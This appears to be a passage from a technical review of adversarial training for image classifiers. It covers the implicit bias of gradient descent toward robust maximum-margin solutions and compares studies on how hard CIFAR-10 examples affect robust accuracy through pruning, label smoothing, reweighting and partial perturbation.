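The ratio matters most late in training. Suppose some linear boundary classifies every training example correctly even under the worst perturbation. Scaling up its weights then scales up every robust margin m − c and lowers the loss, so no finite weights are optimal. As training continues, the weights grow indefinitely while their direction settles.

As the weight vector gets longer, the update concentrates on fewer examples. Two examples with robust margins of 1 and 2 have update weights in a ratio of about 2.3. If the weight vector grows tenfold without changing direction, the robust margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest robust margin influence the direction. These are the support vectors, a term from support vector machines, which find the boundary farthest from the nearest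 examples.

The limiting direction solves

max over ‖w‖₂ = 1 of [ minᵢ yᵢ(w · xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ ]

which means that it makes the smallest robust margin as large as possible. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that adversarial training by gradient descent converges to this direction. They also state the problem as minimising ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖₁ for every example. The solution then has the form

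w = Σ aᵢ (yᵢxᵢ − ε sign(w))

where aᵢ is never negative, and is zero for any example that satisfies its constraint with room to spare. Where a weight is zero, its sign can take any value from −1 to 1. Each term looks like one example's update, with aᵢ in place of the update weight.

Li and colleagues show that minimising ‖w‖₂ + η‖w‖₁ subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 also gives the same direction, for some positive η that depends on the budget. The ℓ1 penalty on the weights therefore still affects the solution after the loss, and hence the penalty on the input gradient, has gone to zero.

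If the perturbation budget is so large that no boundary can classify every example correctly under attack, adversarial training has a single finite solution, the same as that of ordinary training with an explicit ℓ1 penalty on the weights. Every example has a positive update weight at that solution, so no small group of examples determines the result alone.

### How an attack changes the decisive examples

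For fixed weights, the attack subtracts the same c from every margin, so it cannot change which example has the smallest margin. But c depends on the weights, so the attack changes which weights are best, and a different boundary can have different nearest examples.

Suppose two examples, A = (0.4, 0.2) and B = (0.37, 0.28), both have label +1, the budget is 0.3 and the boundary passes through the origin. The table gives the margins of A and B in the direction that ordinary training approaches and in the direction that adversarial training approaches.

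| Direction of the weights | Margin of A | Margin of B | Robust margin of A | Robust margin of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.89, 0.45), ordinary | 0.447 | 0.456 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| (1, 0), adversarial | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.100 | 0.070 |

In each row, the attack leaves the order of A and B unchanged. Ordinary training ends with A as the only support vector. In both examples the second feature is smaller than the budget, so the attacker can erase it and adversarial training eventually gives it no weight. B then becomes the only support vector because its first feature is smaller.

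This cannot happen under an ℓ2 budget, because the attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₂, which is the same for all directions once the weights have length 1. Li and colleagues find that adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks approaches the same direction as ordinary training, provided the data remain separable under attack. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They equate the support vectors with the hardest examples, since the smallest margin means the largest loss. Their experiments instead rank difficulty by each example's average loss under attack over all epochs, so an example that the model fits late can rank as hard without being a support vector at the end of training.

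### How quickly the other examples lose influence

An ℓ2 attack can still change how fast training converges. In ordinary training, each example's weight in the update shrinks as its margin grows, which slows later steps. The attack reduces each margin, which keeps these weights larger. Li and colleagues show that when the attack budget is just below the largest possible margin and is tuned to the number of steps T, the error in direction falls as about 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training.

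Charles and colleagues measure speed by the number of steps it takes to give every example a margin of at least ε. If γ is the largest possible margin, gradient descent on attacked examples needs a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). Ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many. They also analyse a training rule that in each round picks any boundary that correctly classifies all the clean and attacked examples so far. In the worst case, its margin is still small after a number of rounds exponential in the number of features. Classifying the attacked examples correctly is therefore not enough for fast progress. Gradient descent also keeps adjusting the boundary for examples that are classified correctly but lie close to it.

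For ℓ∞ attacks, the convergence proof by Li and colleagues needs learning rates that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features, far smaller than those used in practice. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) remove this restriction by proving that gradient descent on the logistic loss under attack converges to the robust maximum-margin direction for any constant learning rate. After t steps, the distance from this direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, a tighter bound than the earlier 1/√(ln t).

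They show that this rate is the best possible with a dataset of two examples, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both labelled +1, and a budget of ¼. The limit is (1, 0), where both examples have a robust margin of ¼. The budget exactly cancels the first example's second feature, so that example stops changing the second weight once the weight is positive. The second example keeps increasing the second weight, which gives it a slightly larger robust margin than the first. Its coefficient aᵢ is zero in the limit, but its update weight relative to the first example's falls only as 1/ln t.

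After a million steps, that is still about one fourteenth. By the leading-order formula, the direction is then about 0.19 from its limit, an angle of roughly 11 degrees, and it is still 0.12 away after a trillion steps. The support vectors determine the limiting direction, but examples further from the boundary can affect any model trained for a finite number of steps.

Feng and Paudice also prove that no learning rate guarantees a low loss within a fixed number of steps on every dataset. Their counterexample has a single example with one large feature and many features smaller than the budget. The shrinking part of the update makes the small features' weights jump back and forth across zero. Each weight has little effect, but together they keep the loss under attack high. For 100 steps, the construction uses 1.6 billion small features, so it illustrates a worst case rather than ordinary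 data.

### How the optimiser affects the result

The problem above contains two norms. The ℓ1 norm comes from the attack, while the ℓ2 norm comes from gradient descent. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, replace gradient descent with steepest descent in other norms. For data that are separable under attack, and with infinitely small steps, they prove that the weights approach the solution of

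min ‖w‖ᵣ subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖₁ for every i

where the optimiser determines r. Gradient descent has r = 2. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry at each step, has r = 1.

The optimiser can therefore also change which examples determine the solution. For A and B above, coordinate descent approaches (1, 0) even without an attack, so B is its support vector in both standard and adversarial training. The optimiser matters less as the attack budget approaches the largest one the data can withstand, which is 0.37 in this example. At that budget, all these optimisers reach the same solution.

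Tsilivis and colleagues use the term "price of implicit bias" for the robustness lost when the optimiser's norm suits the attack badly. In their simulations with linear models, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well without an attack. With ℓ∞ attacks and few training examples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent. However, their theory favours an ℓ2 norm over an ℓ1 norm when the correct classifier uses most features but each example has only a few non-zero ones.

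How a model's weights are written also affects which solution gradient descent finds. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as a difference of two squares and ran gradient descent on the numbers being squared. The model could still express the same linear classifiers, but its solutions behaved like those of coordinate descent.

### What carries over to deep networks

In a deep network, unlike in the linear analysis, the attack lowers some margins more than others, because the input gradient of the margin differs between images. To first order, the attack lowers an image's margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of that gradient. Suppose two images have margins of 2 and 3 and gradient norms of 50 and 120. With ε = 8/255, their margins fall to about 0.4 and −0.8, so the attack causes only the second image to be misclassified, even though it had the larger clean margin. A small clean margin is therefore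 only a rough guide to which images the penalty acts on most.

Theory about the end of training mostly covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the scores by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. For ordinary training, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) showed that once the loss is low enough, the direction of the parameters approaches a KKT point of a maximum-margin problem. A KKT point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. One of these conditions gives a coefficient of zero to every example whose margin is above the minimum, so the limit still has support vectors.

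Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to homogeneous networks trained against FGSM or PGD. The limit is a KKT point of a problem that maximises the margin on adversarial examples. Tsilivis and colleagues restate the theorem as requiring that the loss under attack goes to zero and that the perturbations stay the same when the parameters are rescaled. The margin is measured on the examples that the attack finds, so if FGSM misses the worst perturbation, a large margin on FGSM examples does not protect against PGD.

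A KKT point also need not be the best solution, or even a good one. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in ordinary training it may not even be a local optimum of the maximum-margin problem, including in two-layer fully connected ReLU networks. The margin is also measured relative to the size of the parameters, not as a distance in pixels, so maximising it does not by itself keep images far from the decision boundary.

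Most networks in this literature are not homogeneous, because they have bias terms or, like ResNets, connections that skip layers. A 2022 survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, described such networks as poorly understood. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extended the KKT result to a class of them, but only for ordinary training. The adversarial theorem also describes a stage that practical training may never reach. Robust overfitting usually begins while the loss under attack is still far from zero.

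Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether the optimiser still matters in networks. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to distinguish 2s from 7s in MNIST, at a budget of 0.2. Sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount, reached a robust test accuracy about 4 points higher than gradient descent did, although both reached 100% on the training images. It also avoided robust overfitting. On convolutional networks with bias terms, gradient descent did better. They write that an exact account of general models is not yet possible, because even the right notion of margin is hard to compute.

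For deep networks, the evidence on single examples is therefore mainly empirical. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and divided the training images into ten groups by difficulty. The loss of the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the losses of the harder groups fell fastest while robust error on test images rose. The update weights predict this shift towards harder images, since easy images stop contributing once their loss under attack is small. However, the learning rate changes during the same period, so the timing alone does not establish that fitting the hard images causes the rise in test error.

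## What happens when examples are removed, reweighted or left unperturbed

A training example can affect a model strongly without making it more robust on new images. Update weights and loss increases measure only the strength of the effect. A photo of a frog labelled "cat", for example, has a high loss and can move the parameters a long way, but in an unhelpful direction. To find out whether an example helps, researchers have to remove it, reweight it or leave it unperturbed during training, and then measure robust accuracy on test images.

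Removing the hardest images can make a network more robust, even though attacking only the hardest images during training works much better than attacking only the easiest.

### Removing the hardest images

Lee and colleagues removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images from PGD training with a budget of 8/255. They again ranked the images by how often a network misclassified them without an attack. They measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack (A³), which is stronger than PGD.

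| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under A³ |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |

In these pruning experiments, the network trained on all 50,000 images for 90 of its 110 epochs, and the hardest images were removed ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate. The comparison therefore mainly measures the effect of hard images in the phase when robust overfitting normally begins. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues left out the 5,000 hardest images from the start. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 48.81%, compared with 46.07% for the full dataset.

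Removing more images raised robust accuracy only up to about 20% of the dataset, after which it declined. The best share to remove also depended on the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest 10% raised accuracy under A³ from 71.96% to 72.64% at a budget of 4/255, but lowered it from 83.04% to 82.70% at 2/255.

The measured effect also depends on the attack. At 8/255, removing the hardest 10% of examples raised accuracy under A³ from 51.80% to 52.56% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.44% to 56.18%. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the clean loss for differences between the predictions on the clean and attacked images.

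Part of the gain may also come from changing the mix of classes. The hardest images are unevenly distributed over the ten classes, so removing them leaves fewer examples of the difficult classes. With TRADES, removing the 5,000 hardest images overall raised accuracy under A³ from 54.08% to 54.64%. Removing the 500 hardest from each class gave 54.22%, and with three other measures of difficulty, balanced removal gave between 53.97% and 54.07%. Lee and colleagues conclude that one should not balance the classes. But a network trained on fewer cats could also gain accuracy overall by misclassifying more cats and fewer images from easier classes, and they did not report accuracy by class for pruning.

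Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that keeping the harder images still helped when training used early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint from before robust accuracy declines. They trained a ResNet-18 on the easiest 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 images in their ranking by average loss under attack, and on the full 50,000. They found the same on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

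These two findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues balanced their subsets by class and plotted accuracy under PGD. Under those two conditions, Lee and colleagues found that pruning gave almost no gain or a small loss. The studies also used different networks and removed the images at different times, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

### Training on hard images alone

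Hard images make a very poor training set by themselves. Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the A³ attack at the perturbation budget used in training.

| Budget | Easiest 10,000 | Hardest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 78.46% | 77.60% |
| 2/255 | 75.66% / 62.00% | 45.47% / 22.54% |
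| 4/255 | 69.65% / 51.51% | 32.17% / 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% / 39.56% | 19.92% / 8.68% |

Without an attack, the hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones. At 8/255, the network trained on the hard images had lower accuracy under attack than the 10% expected from random guessing.

Liu and colleagues found the same failure with class-balanced subsets, so an uneven mix of classes does not explain it. Poor optimisation does not explain it either, because test accuracy stayed close to chance when they trained for up to 600 epochs or changed the learning rate and the optimiser. Robust overfitting occurred in a network trained on 10,000 random images but not in one trained on the 10,000 easiest images.

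They also estimated how fast each network's output could change as its input changed. For training at 8/255, their upper bound on this rate was 39 times as high for the hardest images as for the easiest. The true rates could be much lower than the bounds, but we would expect this difference if fitting hard images under attack requires a steeper function.

A linear model gives one reason why the budget matters. Liu and colleagues treat each class as a round cloud of points, and hard data as clouds whose centres lie close together. The noise is then large compared with the distance between the centres, so training finds a less accurate boundary. If the boundary leaves test examples at an average distance a, an ℓ2 attack with budget ε makes the model misclassify a share

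P(Z > a − ε)

where Z follows a standard normal distribution. Suppose training on easy data gives a distance of 2 and training on hard data a distance of 1.

| Budget ε | Error after easy data | Error after hard data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 points |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 34.1 points |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 38.3 points |
| 3 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 13.6 points |

In Liu and colleagues' formula, the gap grows with the budget ε only until ε is halfway between the two distances, and then shrinks because both models fail on almost everything. Their paper states that the gap always grows. The gap between the update weights of hard and easy examples has a similar limit.

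Both the experiments and the linear model replace easy images with hard ones. They therefore show that hard images cannot substitute for easy ones, but not that hard images do harm when a network trains on both.

### Whether hard images lack robust features

Lee and colleagues explain the harm by assuming that hard images contain no robust features, meaning features that still indicate the correct class after an attack. Under this assumption, a network can resist attacks on a hard training image only by memorising something specific to that image.

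One experiment compared a network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with another trained without the 5,000 hardest. Under attack, the first network eventually classified up to 100% of those 5,000 images correctly, and the second classified 0%. When the 5,000 easiest images were left out instead, the network trained without them still classified many of them correctly.

This is good evidence that the network memorises the hard images, but the selection of those images accounts for part of the contrast. The hard images are those that a network kept misclassifying even while training on them, so one would expect a network that never saw them to fail too. The test also removed all the hard images at once. Suppose 50 of them show trucks from an unusual angle and share a robust feature that no other image has. A network trained without any of the 50 could not learn the feature, so all 50 would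 appear to lack it. Leaving out a random half of the hard images would help distinguish rare features from missing ones.

Whether a feature is robust also depends on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 2/255, training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave 22.5% accuracy under attack, more than twice the rate expected from guessing. Those images must therefore contain some features that survive a small attack.

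Another experiment supports a weaker version of the assumption. Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels and trained on the full dataset. Clean accuracy fell from 86.82% to 82.31%, while accuracy under A³ fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%. Training with the correct labels for these images therefore improved clean accuracy considerably but had almost no effect on accuracy under attack.

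### A mathematical model of memorisation

Lee and colleagues also built their assumption into a model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. It has the following features, each with a variance of 1:

- A robust feature with an average of ηy, where η is larger than the budget ε, so the attacker cannot reverse it on average.
- Many non-robust features with an average of βηy, which is smaller than ε, so the attacker can reverse them.
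- A memorisation feature with an average of ηy on training images but only βηy on new ones.

Normal images have the robust feature and the non-robust ones, while hard images have the memorisation feature in place of the robust one. Adversarial training gives the non-robust features no weight. With m normal and n hard training images, it gives the robust feature a weight of m/√(m² + n²) and the memorisation feature a weight of n/√(m² + n²). Adding hard images therefore shifts weight from the robust feature to the memorisation feature, which fails under attack on new images.

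From this, Lee and colleagues prove that as n grows, robust test accuracy falls on both normal and hard images, while clean accuracy on hard images rises. This matches the trade-off in their pruning results.

The proofs depend on the classifier adding a nonzero constant b to its score, with b staying fixed as n changes. This assumption has little to do with memorisation. A normal test image has no memorisation feature, so adding hard training images only shrinks its score relative to b. If b is zero, shrinking the score never changes its sign, so the hard images do no harm.

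For example, let η be 2, ε be 1 and b be 0.5. Adding three hard images for every four normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal test images from 81.2% to 79.7%. If b is 0, robust accuracy is 84.1% with or without the hard images. The two classes are symmetric, so 0 is also the best value for b. The model therefore explains why hard images might fail to help, but not why they would make a well-fitted classifier less robust.

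### Softening the labels of hard images

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real images do not divide neatly into normal and hard, and that the best number to remove is difficult to find. They therefore keep every image but soften the labels in proportion to difficulty:

1. Train for 90 epochs and count how often the network misclassifies each clean image.
2. Rescale the counts to a score s from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest.
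3. Give the correct class a target probability of 1 − (1 − λ)s and divide the rest equally among the other classes.

With λ = 0.5, the value used on CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps its one-hot label. An image with a difficulty score of 0.2 gets a target of 0.9 for its correct class, and the hardest image gets 0.5.

The table compares this with other changes to PGD training. Uniform smoothing gives every image a target of 0.9, close to the average target under the proportional method. "Lower weights" means multiplying each image's loss by a factor that is smaller for harder images.

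| Change to training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Remove the hardest 10% | 86.44% | 56.18% | 52.56% |
| Lower weights on hard images | 86.10% | 57.32% | 53.20% |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 57.20% | 51.99% |
| Smoothing in proportion to difficulty | 87.13% | 58.43% | 54.03% |

Proportional smoothing had the highest robust accuracy, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Uniform smoothing barely helped against A³, which agrees with the earlier finding that label smoothing reduces robust overfitting only if it softens the right labels. In longer, 200-epoch runs, accuracy under A³ was 53.98% with proportional smoothing and 52.84% with temporal ensembling.

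The improvement extended to the harder classes. Under A³, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 68.7% on the five easier classes and from 36.0% to 39.4% on the five harder ones. On SVHN, however, smoothing seemed to cause gradient masking. Accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³.

The experiments support gradual label softening more strongly than the theory does. Lee and colleagues derive the proportional rule by minimising an expression that is linear in the smoothing factors, each restricted to between 0.5 and 1. A linear expression reaches its minimum at the ends of these ranges, so every image should get either a full label or a target of 0.5. With two classes, a target of 0.5 carries no information about the label, so the derivation leads to a cut-off much like pruning.

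### Keeping images with small input gradients

*The Easy Path to Robustness* ranks images by their average input gradient norm over N epochs of ordinary training:

(1/N) Σ ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂

Its selection method, EasyCore, keeps the images with the smallest average loss gradients. Confident predictions shrink the loss gradient, so the ranking partly reflects how early the network learns each image. The paper argues that leaving out images with large gradients gives a smoother decision boundary. The curvature of that boundary is different from the curvature of the loss around an image, and the latter may weaken attacks during training.

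The next table compares EasyCore with random selection of images when both keep 60% of the dataset. All attacks are PGD-20, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Dataset and training | Attack budget | EasyCore | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.8/255 | 89.57% / 56.11% | 93.30% / 49.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.8/255 | 72.01% / 31.88% | 73.76% / 24.45% |
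| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 79.45% / 48.01% | 78.07% / 46.27% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 8/255 | 50.25% / 25.53% | 47.54% / 22.40% |

The largest gains in the table come from ordinary training, where the attack had only a tenth of the usual budget. For TRADES, the paper used the full budget of 8/255 but did not check the results with AutoAttack or A³. EasyCore also did worse than random selection in a few settings, including TRADES training on 40% of a 100-class version of ImageNet (51.66% compared with 52.76%).

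The result tables compare subsets only with each other, not with the full dataset. They are evidence about which images to keep when training on only some of them, but they do not establish that the remaining images do harm. The trend in the results suggests that those images help. As EasyCore kept 5%, 20%, 40% and 60% of CIFAR-10 under TRADES, adding harder images each time, robust accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.7%, 44.5% and 48.0%.

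### Giving hard images more weight

Other methods increase the influence of hard images. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) adds a term to the loss that emphasises images the model gets wrong. GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) gives more weight to images close to the decision boundary. It estimates closeness by counting the PGD steps needed to change the predicted class.

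MART's gains largely disappeared under a stronger attack when Lee and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| TRADES | 85.66% | 58.46% | 54.08% |
| MART | 83.90% | 59.05% | 52.19% |

MART was the most robust of the three under PGD, but under A³ it was almost two points worse than TRADES, and its lead over ordinary PGD training shrank from 2.6 points to 0.4. Liu and colleagues cite 2021 work by Hitaj and colleagues that found GAIRAT vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence.

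In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues compared several of these methods with TRADES and found that both MART and GAIRAT made robust overfitting worse. GAIRAT was more robust than TRADES on the hardest 30% of test images but less robust on the easiest 30%.

Reducing the weight of hard images has also had mixed results. Liu and colleagues weighted each image by the probability that the model assigned to the correct class under attack. In a fast form of adversarial training that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs, this weighting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. When they fine-tuned a robust network on extra data for five epochs, the weighting raised accuracy from 55.49% to 56.41%.

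But when Lee and colleagues used the same weights in standard PGD training, accuracy under A³ fell from 51.81% to 21.93%, and clean accuracy fell to 25.91%. Their own difficulty weights worked in the same setting. The results probably differ because the failed method recalculates its weights from the current model. An image the model classifies badly gets little weight, so the model learns little from it and continues to classify it badly. Weights based on a count of past mistakes avoid this feedback loop.

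### Changing the fit and the robustness penalty separately

TRADES has one term for fitting clean images and another for resisting attacks, so researchers can vary the two separately for hard and easy images. Ge and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 after the first cut in the learning rate, using the hardest and easiest 30% of training images. They measured difficulty by a running average of the probability the model assigns to the correct class under attack.

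Raising the clean term's weight on hard images from 1 to 1.5 increased clean accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also greatly reduced clean accuracy. The same changes had little effect on easy images, which the network already fitted well. So in this experiment, fitting the labels of hard images contributed to robust overfitting, even without any increase in the penalty for failing to resist attacks.

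The robustness term had a default weight of 6. Lowering the weight on hard images gained more clean accuracy per point of robustness lost than lowering it on easy images. Raising it on easy images gained more robustness per point of clean accuracy lost than raising it on hard images. Ge and colleagues therefore recommend a weak robustness penalty on hard images and a strong one on easy images.

Applying the same idea to single-step training, with shorter attack steps for harder images, prevented catastrophic overfitting in a 100-epoch run on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 89.22%, compared with 76.13% for the original method's best checkpoint before collapse, but accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly lower (37.27% compared with 38.94%). Adding the adaptive steps to GradAlign raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.41% to 40.58%.

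An earlier method, instance-adaptive adversarial training, also adjusts the perturbation budget for each image. Liu and colleagues found that it gave hard images smaller budgets, with a correlation of 0.88 between difficulty and budget size.

### Attacking only some of the images

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, trained on every image but attacked only a fixed subset. The rest stayed clean throughout training, so any robustness on test images like these had to transfer from the attacked subset. They mostly used ℓ2 budgets (0.5 on CIFAR-10) and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

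In the first experiment, only one class was attacked during training. When that class was cats, the network correctly classified 37.8% of attacked test images from the other nine classes. Attacking only cars gave 17.1%, and ordinary training gives almost 0%. The transfer did not follow visual similarity, since attacking cats gave 53% robust accuracy on trucks and attacking cars gave only 35%. Classes that were harder to classify generally transferred more robustness.

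Next, they chose which individual images to attack based on difficulty, measured by the entropy of a normally trained network's predictions. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. Attacking the hardest images first gave much higher robust accuracy than attacking the easiest first. The weak result for easy images is consistent with their small contribution to the implicit gradient penalty.

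Attacking randomly chosen images during training worked about as well as attacking the hardest ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The hardest images should have had a clear advantage if closeness to the decision boundary were what mattered. Losch and colleagues suggest that a diverse set of attacked images is more important. Attacking a random half of the images recovered most of the robustness of full adversarial training.

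Robustness also transferred to new datasets. Losch and colleagues froze a trained network and fitted a small new classifier on top of it for another task. Attacking about 30% of the original training images nearly matched full adversarial training on the new task, as long as the attacked images got extra weight in the loss. Attacking hard images again worked better than attacking easy ones, and attacking random images worked about as well as attacking hard ones, or better.

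### Differences between the measures of difficulty

These studies define "hard" in different ways. Their measures of difficulty are easy to compare in logistic regression, where each one depends only on the margin. The table uses the margins of −2, 0.5 and 4 from the earlier example, where −2 is a confident mistake.

| Measure | Used by | Margin −2 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Liu and colleagues | 2.13 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
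| Misclassified (1) or not (0) | Lee and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input gradient, divided by the length of the weights | *The Easy Path to Robustness* | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the correct class (low means hard) | Ge and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Entropy | Losch and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

Entropy is the only one of these measures that ranks the uncertain example as harder than the confident mistake, because it ignores the label. An image with a wrong label can therefore be among the hardest by loss but only moderately hard by entropy. This may help to explain why hard images looked useful to Losch and colleagues and harmful to Lee and colleagues. The difference is less sharp in deep networks, because the studies average over many epochs, during which the network's predictions change.

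Liu et al. and Ge et al. measure difficulty on attacked images, while the other three studies measure it on clean images. When Liu et al. ranked CIFAR-10 images both ways, an image's position differed by 17 percentile points on average, about half the difference expected between unrelated rankings. Changing the network or the length of training moved images by less than 4 points. Average loss and average number of mistakes had a correlation of about 0.95.

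The comparisons differ even more than the measures. Losch and colleagues kept every image in training and chose which ones to attack, whereas Lee and colleagues removed images. Their results are compatible if images of intermediate difficulty are the most useful ones to attack and the very hardest are not worth fitting under attack at 8/255. The decline in robust accuracy after removing more than about 20% of the images also fits this explanation, since by then pruning is removing images that help.
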